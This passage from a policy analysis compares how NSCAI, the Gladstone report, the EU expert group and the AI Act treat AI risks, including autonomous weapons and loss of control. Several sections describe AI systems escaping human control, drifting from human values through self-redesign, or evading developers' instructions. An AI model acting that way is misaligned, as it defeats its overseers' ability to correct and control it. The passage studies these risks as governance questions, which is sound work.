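The commissioners expected AI to become a weapon of first resort because it would let a hostile state do damage without open war. They described AI-written disinformation, automated cyberattacks and cheap drones fitted with targeting software. Unlike the two business commissions, they gave substantial attention to criminals and terrorists. Many of the tools were publicly available and could run on ordinary computers, and Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenia in October 2020 had just shown how far autonomous weapons had spread. The commissioners concluded that defenders would need AI as well, because human operators are too slow to stop such attacks. They treated almost every threat in the report as another reason to adopt AI quickly.

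That made unreliable systems a serious problem. A footnote in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* lists the weaknesses of machine learning at the time: models can pick up and amplify bias from their training data, are hard to interpret, and often fail on tasks slightly different from the ones they learned. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* proposes remedies, mainly better testing, because if systems behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", and Congress will stop funding them. This is close to the Chamber commission's argument about public trust, but concerns soldiers instead of customers. It supports extensive testing but gives no particular weight to rare disasters, since a system can work well enough to win its operators' confidence and still fail terribly once.

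The commission looked beyond authoritarian governments when it discussed surveillance, which the two business bodies mostly had not done. The NSCAI's draft described China's monitoring of its Uyghur minority, then added that over half of the world's advanced democracies also used AI surveillance. It accepted that these systems have lawful purposes but wanted "wise restraints" on them. The final report has a chapter on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mentioned their protection in the title of its summary, *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021). The commissioners asked security agencies to assess how AI systems affect Americans' rights and to make it easier for people to seek redress. These protections cover only government actions, so they would not help someone rejected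 for a job by a company's software.

### Why the commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon picks out and strikes targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, concludes that such weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are well designed and tested and a human commander authorises their use. The commissioners judged the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to ensure this, and found little evidence that rival countries had equally rigorous ones.

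In the commission's view, a commander who authorises an attack on a target or group of targets remains responsible for it, even if the weapon completes every later step by itself. How often a human must renew that approval depends on the setting. A weapon that spends hours over a city needs more frequent approval than one in the open ocean, where little changes and there are few civilians. The commissioners thought a rule requiring human approval of every step would backfire, because commanders might turn to cruder unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

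They gave several reasons for opposing a global treaty against these weapons:

- Governments had discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and a loose one might cover weapons the United States already used.
- Nobody could verify compliance, since autonomy is a matter of software and inspectors would need to read the code inside other countries' weapons.
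- Russia and China would probably sign and then cheat, so the treaty would restrain only the countries that obey treaties.
- If American allies joined without the United States, their forces would find it harder to fight together.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* was mostly critical, contrasting the commission's confidence with the view of human rights and arms control specialists that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the laws of war. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the commissioners had identified the sources of unpredictability, such as machines interacting in untested ways, but discussed them as causes of escalation between states and said too little about civilians. The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose its specific target, so an unpredictable weapon endangers anyone nearby.

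The commissioners were more alarmed about escalation. They feared that AI would speed up fighting until leaders had no time to calm a crisis, and that untested systems would misread each other's signals. The most concrete of NSCAI's five recommendations on escalation was for the United States to declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. The others were talks with both countries about AI and crises, common standards with allies, research on how to verify arms control for AI weapons, and research on keeping such weapons from terrorists.

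The nuclear recommendation is hard to reconcile with the rejection of a ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but thought it could still make everyone safer, because a state that believes its rivals are being careful has less reason to automate its own arsenal. The same reasoning could support an unverifiable promise about other weapons. But the nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons the Pentagon wanted. The military value of those weapons was probably a stronger reason for rejecting the treaty than the difficulty of verification, though the commissioners remained open to limits on particular types if someone found a way to check compliance.

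### What three research groups asked for

In May 2020 the commission invited public comments. One reply, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which all work on dangers that could affect all of humanity. They argued that competition between great powers could not be the only focus of AI security policy, since a state that races for advantage may deploy systems too early, provoke its rivals or cause an accident.

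They came closest to getting what they wanted on escalation. They had asked for human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular", and for safety talks with rivals as well as allies, and the final report includes both. They also wanted expanded emergency lines between governments, a more practical measure than the general dialogue the commission recommended.

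The groups asked for a presidential order on autonomous weapons that would cover proliferation, nuclear instability and escalation, and would have the State Department study possible international rules, including a ban. The commission addressed all three dangers but opposed a ban outright. The groups had also suggested that the commissioners publish their disagreements if they could not agree. The final vote was unanimous, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), and the commission published no dissent.

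The three groups also asked the Pentagon to test for "tail risks", unlikely failures with catastrophic results such as a major escalation or mass casualties. They wanted an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, to be able to review the tests. They quoted the commission's earlier statement that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction", and worried that officers would be rewarded for speed. The final report's case for testing emphasizes winning users' confidence instead of addressing these concerns.

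They also asked the commission to treat pandemics and climate change as security problems, and to reduce emissions from training AI. The January draft cites both crises as reasons to broaden the idea of national security, and describes AI as a tool for dealing with them. This addresses the first request but not the one about emissions.

### General AI and loss of control

The groups also asked intelligence agencies to give artificial general intelligence "particular attention" in their forecasts because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty".

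In a short passage of the January draft, the commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They thought the United States should not shy away from working towards it. The passage contains no warning about what such a system might do.

The final report kept the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" but added a warning that the draft passage lacked. The commissioners wrote that advances might bring "inflection points or leaps in capabilities", and with them new risks, so the country would need new policies and techniques to keep AI systems aligned with its goals and values. They advised the government to monitor progress and invest accordingly. This is the closest the commission came to discussing loss of control. The warning is an early acknowledgement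 of the risk by an official American body, but it leaves out how a system might come to act against people's wishes and what anyone should do if it did.

The commissioners seem to have been brief because they thought the matter remote, as most specialists would have in early 2021. Some people at the commission already knew the subject. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction, and Horvitz had organised a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of the field. *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) reports that many on the team behind it, which included former commission staff, had followed general AI since the commission's early days. The mandate also left room for the subject, since it had a clause on the evolution of AI and how to manage it, which the three research groups had pointed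 out to the commissioners.

### Grades for the nine risks

These grades are based on the chairs' letter, the opening chapters, the chapter on autonomous weapons and the official summaries of the other chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report*. For the introduction, they are based on the January draft.

| Risk | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Recommended on | Assessment of security agencies' AI for its effects on civil rights |
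| Privacy and surveillance | Recommended on | The same assessments; redress for people whom government AI harms |
| Jobs and working conditions | Mentioned | Automation of routine office work, described as a benefit |
| Concentration of power | Recommended on | Public research infrastructure, so that AI breakthroughs do not belong to "only a few big companies and powerful states" |
| Environmental harm | Mentioned | Climate change as a crisis that AI can help with; chips that use less energy |
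| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Recommended on | Research to keep autonomous weapons from terrorists |
| Military accident and escalation | Recommended on | Human control of nuclear launches; talks with Russia and China |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | A warning that future systems must stay aligned with human goals |
| Falling behind a rival country | Recommended on | The subject of half the report |

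The grades for jobs and the environment are generous, because the commissioners raised both subjects without treating AI as the cause of harm. Workers appear in the report mainly as talent in short supply. A stricter reader would grade both "absent", as with the Chamber commission on the environment, but would first need to search the detailed "blueprints" for agencies that go with the chapters.

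The commission's report gets a higher grade on concentration of power than either business report because Schmidt and Work named the dominance of a few companies as a worry and proposed public funding in response. That funding doesn't limit the companies, and part of it was for shared cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell.

### From quarterly memos to statute

Before issuing their final report, the commissioners sent Congress recommendations in batches timed to the yearly defence act, and by March 2021 lawmakers had adopted some of them. NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* includes draft legislative language so that congressional aides could copy proposals into a bill. The selection of members also helped, because leaders of the armed services committees, which write the defence act, had picked some of the commissioners.

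| What the commission proposed | What Congress enacted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A national research resource that gives scientists shared computing and data | Section 5106 of the 2021 defence act | A task force to plan the resource |
| A steering committee on new technology, with defence and intelligence chiefs as joint chairs | Section 236 of the 2021 defence act | The defence secretary may set one up, and no intelligence chief shares the chair |
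| About $35 billion to rebuild chip manufacturing | Section 9902 of the 2021 defence act, then the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | The first act created the grants and the second supplied $39 billion |
| Guidelines for responsible AI in security agencies | Section 7224 of the 2023 defence act | The White House budget office must consider the guidelines when it writes rules for federal agencies |
| A National Technology Foundation | Section 10381 of the CHIPS and Science Act | A new directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation |

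NSCAI (2021) proposed a new foundation to fund research in eight fields, including AI, biotechnology and chips. It called the foundation a "strategic imperative" but conceded that a new institution would be hard to establish. Congress agreed that the government should fund technology in such fields, but gave the job to an existing agency.

The commission's influence on the rest is hard to determine. Semiconductor companies had already lobbied for the chip money and a university campaign had called for the research resource, so the commission was joining existing coalitions. The steering committee is better evidence of its influence, because few people outside the commission were asking for one. The commissioners thought the enacted version was too weak, however, and repeated their request in the final report. The 2023 act is the best evidence, since it refers to the commission's guidelines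 by name.

The government also adopted one of the commission's safety recommendations, that the Pentagon affirm human control of nuclear weapons in its next Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had wanted that commitment from both China and Russia. The 2025 defence act then made it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires human action.

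Funding for competition and a rule on nuclear launches therefore both became law or official policy, but they faced very different obstacles. The chip grants cost tens of billions of dollars, while the nuclear commitment cost little, required no new agency, and had no organised opponent. The three research groups' proposal to require outside reviewers to test military AI for rare disasters would have taken the Pentagon time and reduced some of its control.

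### The Gladstone report of 2024

In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a very small company that briefed officials on AI, to study the security risks of advanced systems. Because Gladstone was a contractor, the study had no appointed members and no vote. According to OODA Loop, Gladstone's three authors spoke with more than 200 people, including government employees and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Many of the safety staff they met worried about the incentives driving their own executives.

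The resulting report, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, was published in March 2024 and named two catastrophic risks, weaponisation and loss of control. According to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, it warned that these could lead to human extinction and compared the possible effect on global security to the introduction of nuclear weapons. The government-funded report centred on risks that the NSCAI had covered in a few sentences three years earlier.

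Gladstone's remedies were also far stricter than those of the NSCAI, which had wanted more computing and research. Gladstone proposed a new federal agency, a legal limit on the computing power a company could use to train a model without permission, and a possible ban on publishing the inner workings of the most powerful models. It treated competition between AI companies as a cause of the danger, because a company that fears its rivals has less reason to slow down.

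The two reports differ partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them, and partly because Gladstone interviewed people inside the companies whose job was to think about the risks. Anonymous interviews can show that insiders are afraid, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely the feared event is. The State Department distanced itself from the document, which carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. Congress did not enact the proposed limit on computing. Congressional leaders made their first serious attempt at something comparable in the Senate talks of September 2026, which included a power to block the release of an unsafe model.

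### A Manhattan Project for general AI

Eight months after Gladstone's warning, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave nearly the opposite advice. The commission is a permanent panel that Congress set up in 2000, and it reports every year on the relationship between the two countries. On November 19, 2024, it published 32 recommendations. The first, MeriTalk reported, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence and acquire it. By the commission's definition, such a system would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

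To reach that goal, it proposed that Congress fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give the project the highest priority for supplies. Its recommendations do not mention AI safety or alignment, though they include a call for an inquiry into the safety testing of imported consumer products.

The Manhattan Project analogy is odd, because the review commission described a machine that would outthink everyone but saw danger only in China's getting it first. The scientists of the original project examined the danger of their own work, calculating whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Congressional leaders fill the commission's twelve seats, and industry did not dominate them, although one prominent supporter of the proposal, Jacob Helberg, was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence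 software company.

Former staff of the NSCAI had moved in the same direction. After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt funded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), led by Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, sent in late 2024, proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project so that America would win the competition for general AI. In under four years, general AI had gone from a passage about something decades away to an urgent national goal, but the danger was still defined as America coming second.

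### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, took a more cautious approach. Section 1535 required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it.

The committee focuses on AI more advanced than anything that existed when the act passed, including artificial general intelligence. It must forecast how the technology will develop, follow what China and other adversaries are doing, and write a policy for how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. It must report to Congress in early 2027.

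Congress thus made general AI part of defence planning by law less than five years after the NSCAI's final report, and included oversight and risk in the same mandate as rivalry. The three research groups had asked for roughly this in 2020. But the committee's members are Pentagon officials, and the act requires them to plan only for their department's use of AI and places no duties on the companies that build the models.

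## The European Union's expert group and the AI Act

The European Union has put binding duties on companies that build AI models, which Congress had not done by December 2026. The EU's law grew out of the work of an advisory body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission appointed 52 experts to the group in June 2018 and asked them for ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group published the guidelines on April 8, 2019 and the recommendations that June. It then spent a year on a self-assessment checklist and advice for particular sectors, and its mandate ended in July 2020.

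Early in the group's work, some members wanted to name uses of AI that Europe should never allow and to warn about systems that might escape human control. The group softened both proposals before it published the guidelines, but some of the original material later returned in the AI Act or its accompanying code of practice.

### Who sat on the group

Breton (2022) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* that the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry held 46% of the seats, close to its share on the US Chamber of Commerce's commission and well below the two-thirds it held on the Atlantic Council's.

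Other counts differ, partly because the Commission replaced members who left. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) placed 26 of 56 members on the business side. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta also counted 26, out of the original 52, by including lobby associations as well as companies. They found only four experts in ethics. They also noted that the software company SAP was connected to the group through an employee, its lobby association, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

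Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, called six civil society seats "very, very low". His confederation got its own seat only when a smaller union gave one up. According to internal documents reported by EUobserver, the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. Breton replied that the group's work covered research, business, data protection and law as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different sizes and sectors. That is a good reason to appoint many companies, but it doesn't explain why civil society got so few seats.

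Industry also had links to members outside its 23 seats. EUobserver found that at least nine academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding from large technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded the Oxford laboratory of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher on the group, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the money had affected their advice. Mohamed Abdalla, a Toronto researcher who has studied technology companies' lobbying, thought the money mainly influenced who held the posts it funded, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for them.

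### From red lines to "critical concerns"

A red line is a use of AI that should be banned outright. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group gave the job of defining red lines to Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they proposed four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring of citizens, as in China
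- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines

Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He recalled industry members saying, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl directed DigitalEurope, an association whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not answer EUobserver's questions, so the published account comes from her opponents. However, two of them described similar events, and the texts are consistent with what they said.

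The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for comment in December 2018. The draft already had a section called "Critical concerns raised by AI", which covers the same four subjects, so the group had adopted the milder label before the public saw any text. The members added that they had not agreed on how far these subjects were a concern and that they might shorten the list.

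The draft still took firm positions on some issues. It said that a person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine, and that organisations that identify people automatically should assume by default that those people have not consented. The members backed a European Parliament resolution calling for a binding common position on autonomous weapons, but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. They also accepted that scoring people in a limited field, such as schools or driving licences, could be legitimate if people understood the method and ideally could opt out.

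The change of label matters because a company can respond to a concern by weighing it against other aims and recording its reasons. Metzinger's complaint that the final text had "no more non-negotiable ethical principles" goes slightly too far. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, quotes two passages from the final version that set limits. In one, the group calls human dignity absolute, so nobody may trade it off against other goals. In the other, it advises developers not to go ahead with a system in its planned form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Smuha is a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knows its work well but is not a neutral source.

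The group therefore kept the idea of an absolute limit but applied it to principles instead of products. This is much easier for a company to accept, because it can more easily argue that its scoring system respects human dignity than that it isn't a scoring system.

Industry members did not win every argument. When Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, suggested copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. The group also decided against writing its drafts in Google Docs.

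### The passage on long-term risks

The December draft had a fifth concern, which the members called "highly controversial" among themselves. They wrote that some long-term dangers seemed very unlikely but could do enormous harm, and gave three examples: machines with conscious experience, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision.

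A footnote explains how the third could lead to loss of control. If an AI system designs a more powerful successor, which then designs another, the systems might drift away from human values even if the first one's designers built those values in carefully, because nothing guarantees that goals will stay the same through repeated redesign. The members proposed spending money to reduce uncertainty about such risks.

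The National Security Commission on AI did not explain this risk as clearly in its report two years later. Its commissioners added a short warning about loss of control between their draft and their final version, whereas the European group removed its explanation.

The passage also had opponents outside industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Floridi both threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Floridi's laboratory had funding from Google and Microsoft, but that is weak evidence that he was acting for them, since many AI researchers at the time dismissed such scenarios as science fiction.

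Smuha reports that the expert group's members argued about general AI and machine morality until the last hour of their last meeting. On the most controversial points, including this one, they often did not split by whether they came from industry, academia or civil society. Most members accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they disagreed on whether these scenarios counted as risks at all. The more than 500 public comments on the draft were just as divided.

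The opponents had some good reasons. The group was writing practical guidance, and a hospital buying diagnostic software cannot use a paragraph on machine consciousness. The draft also put consciousness, which no accepted theory explains, next to self-improving AI, so readers who found the first far-fetched might dismiss the second too. But the argument about self-improvement does not depend on machines being conscious, so the group could have kept it and dropped the passage on consciousness.

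In the final guidelines, the group kept a short paragraph asking for regular review of long-term concerns, although Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely". The group removed the account of how a system might get out of control and moved general AI, conscious machines and superintelligence to a footnote, adding that many members thought them unrealistic.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he had helped Metzinger prepare some text for the guidelines, without success. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

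### The charge of ethics washing

When the guidelines came out, Metzinger attacked them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document on the subject in the world. He makes two main criticisms in the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

The first concerns the group's central idea, "trustworthy AI". Metzinger called it conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. If an untrustworthy company has reliable AI, it can behave badly more effectively. He thought the phrase served to develop future markets, and that ethical debate served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

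His second criticism was of "ethics washing", in which companies encourage discussion of ethics in order to postpone laws. He told Klöver and Fanta that every extra month of debate lets a company keep its business model unchanged for another month. He thought politicians sometimes did the same. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he called on universities to take control of the debate away from industry.

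Smuha replied to both kinds of criticism, which commenters had made of the draft. The group had changed its text to make clear that trustworthiness also applied to the people and organisations around an AI system, which largely meets the first objection. On the second, she argued that people who attacked the group for issuing voluntary guidelines were blaming the wrong body, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the group was also writing recommendations on new ones. After some commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, the group set up a small legal team to distinguish them and made "lawful" a separate requirement.

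She also pointed out that the group adopted documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the rest. But consensus also lets a determined faction block a text, which weakens this defence. Both the industry members' ultimatum and the threat from Dignum and Floridi worked in this way. Critics could have refused to sign and published a dissent, as the rules allowed any member to do, but nobody did, and Metzinger signed with the others.

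Later events count against the prediction that ethics would replace law. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The full proposal took longer, but the EU did pass a binding act. The guidelines did cause some delay, because the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 to finish them, but it still published its policy recommendations on schedule in June 2019. Metzinger's complaint about content has held up better than his complaint about timing.

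### Grades for the nine risks

These grades cover the final guidelines of April 2019.

| Risk | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Recommended on | One of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI, with questions for developers to check |
| Privacy and surveillance | Recommended on | Another of the seven; tracking of individuals is a "critical concern" |
| Jobs and working conditions | Recommended on | Advice to inform and consult workers when an organisation introduces AI |
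| Concentration of power | Mentioned | Unequal power between employers and workers, or businesses and consumers |
| Environmental harm | Recommended on | Advice to examine the energy that training consumes and choose less harmful options |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | Recommended on | Steps to protect AI systems from attack and abuse |
| Military accident and escalation | Recommended on | Support for the European Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons |
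| Loss of control | Mentioned | A brief call for regular review, with general AI in a footnote |
| Falling behind a rival country | Mentioned | "Responsible competitiveness" as a benefit of trustworthy AI |

The group covered all nine risks and made some recommendation on six, but only as voluntary advice to companies. The grade on misuse is generous because the advice concerns attacks on AI systems more than attacks that use them. A reader who gives weight to human oversight, another of the seven requirements, might grade loss of control one step higher. The members wrote in the December draft that a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, but they had ordinary systems in mind and assumed that a person could always step in.

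The US Chamber of Commerce's commission left out the environment, and the date of its report is little excuse. More than four years earlier, the High-Level Expert Group on AI had listed in its draft the computing power that AI needs, the data warehouses, and the minerals for batteries, which often come from uncertified mines in poor countries with inhumane working conditions.

The group also went further than the Chamber's commission on workers' rights. In a footnote to the draft, it gave employees a right to decide "individually and collectively" how AI systems operate in their workplace. The Teamsters official Doug Bloch asked the Chamber's commissioners for something similar, but they made no recommendation on it. This may be because only the European group included a trade union.

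The expert group differed most from the American reports in its attitude to rival powers. It wanted Europe to lead in AI and argued, like the Chamber's commission, that people will not adopt technology they distrust. But it treated ethics as Europe's competitive advantage, a way to "develop a unique brand of AI", and none of its recommendations depended on beating China.

### From recommendations to a law

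Red lines began to return within three months. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed about them, were jointly responsible for drafting the policy recommendations of June 2019. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the experts opposed mass surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. According to Smuha, they asked lawmakers to explore binding rules on the guidelines' "critical concerns". They also wanted lawmakers to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and checks before release for AI that could significantly affect people's lives.

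The change of audience may have made this easier. The guidelines set out what companies should do, whereas the recommendations were for governments to consider laws, which companies would have further chances to influence. Even so, Pachl told EUobserver that the part on regulation was "rather watered-down".

The European Commission describes the expert group's work as central to its approach to AI and lists its own February 2020 White Paper among the results. Two ethicists from the group disagreed, writing in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

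The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It used risk-based regulation, with four tiers:

- The Commission wanted to ban a few practices outright, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.
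- Chatbots and some other systems would have to make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, such as spam filters, would face no new duties.

EUobserver reported that the Commission drew on only five of the group's seven requirements. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being, which it called "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". During the negotiations, lawmakers brought back environmental concerns in a small way by requiring developers of general-purpose models to record how much energy their models use.

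EU lawmakers agreed on the act in December 2023. It took effect in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The table shows what became of the guidelines' four proposed red lines and their passage on loss of control in the law.

| Subject | Who brought it back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | The expert group in June 2019, then the Commission in 2021 | A ban, which lawmakers extended to private companies |
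| Identification by face | The Commission in 2021; Parliament pressed for a wider ban | A ban on live use by police in public, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats |
| Hidden AI systems | The expert group in June 2019, then the Commission in 2021 | A duty to tell people, from August 2026 |
| Autonomous weapons | The expert group in June 2019 | Nothing; the act exempts military AI |
| Loss of control | National governments and Parliament in 2022 and 2023, then the writers of the code of practice | A duty on developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk |

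Three of the four red lines became law in some form, so the industry members' victory in 2019 was temporary. Unlike the expert group, the elected politicians who passed the act did not need DigitalEurope's consent. The fourth red line failed because national governments guard their control of defence and would not have let the EU regulate their weapons in a law about products.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

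The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. This resembled the Chamber commission's principle of neutrality and left the same gap, because a powerful model with no fixed use did not fit any of the risk tiers. National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, added provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022. Parliament added duties for developers of such models in June 2023, after ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The Future of Life Institute, one of the three research groups that had written to the National Security Commission in 2020, had campaigned for such rules.

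In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the proposed duties on developers of general-purpose models with voluntary codes of conduct. Two prominent start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, built such models. The compromise set two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training material. If a model also poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

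A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the duties, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups commented. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had not sat on the 2018 group, chaired one of the working groups on safety. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

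Six years earlier, the expert group had mentioned the same subject only in a footnote. AI systems had improved greatly since then, and so had the evidence. Lawmakers could worry about a model that evades its developers' instructions without believing in conscious machines.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the code's definition of loss of control with others. The code's definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's because it includes cases where people may later regain control, while the International AI Safety Report counts only cases with no clear way to regain it. Stix and colleagues warned that without an agreed meaning, officials could raise false alarms over minor failures and miss early signs of serious ones.

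They suggested sorting loss-of-control cases by how many people are harmed, how badly, and how hard the incident is to stop. "Deviation", the lowest degree, causes limited damage that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. For now, they advised organisations to limit where they use an AI system and which tools and permissions it has, because nobody yet understands well which abilities would make a model dangerous.

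The code is voluntary, and a developer can show by other means that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. It is not among the four risks named in the final version, although developers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. Large developers seem to have objected more to some kinds of risk than others, since several already tested their own models for weapons knowledge and signs of escaping control.

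### The dispute over the code and the standards

The day before the Commission published the code, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent the Commission the digital rights network EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories wrote that civil society had long criticised both the code and the technical standards as "heavily influenced by industry". One of them, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, had complained to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. The Commission had also not yet set up the advisory forum that the act provides for to give civil society a formal role.

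Standards matter because the act describes its requirements only in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy and leaves engineers to work out what that means for a given product. European standards bodies write the detailed standards, largely with experts whose employers pay for their time, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. A risk can therefore be left out of the standards after the act has passed, and few politicians read them.

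By 2025 the standards were late, and some companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the act until they were ready. EDRi's signatories thought this especially unfair because they held industry mainly responsible for the delay. Their letter does not show who delayed which standard, so the accusation remains unproven. Large companies do supply much of the expertise, but writing standards for a new technology is also slow.

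### The omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the act through an "omnibus", a single bill that changes several laws. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices a year later. Under the proposal, the rules would apply once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2, 2027 for the main rules and August 2, 2028 for the product rules.

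The Commission answered governments' questions in a presentation that the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. It said that the original timetable "did not match the time required" for the preparations. It also reminded them that the standards are voluntary and that companies can meet the high-risk requirements without them. This weakens the argument for waiting, though a company that complies without a standard takes a greater legal risk.

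Several other changes would reduce companies' duties or shift them:

- Companies would no longer have a binding duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission and national governments would encourage training instead.
- A company that decided its system was exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to register it in a public database. It would still have to document its reasons, and authorities could overrule it and impose fines.
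- The AI Office would supervise systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 staff for this, compared with 117 across the national authorities.
- Small companies would get simpler procedures.

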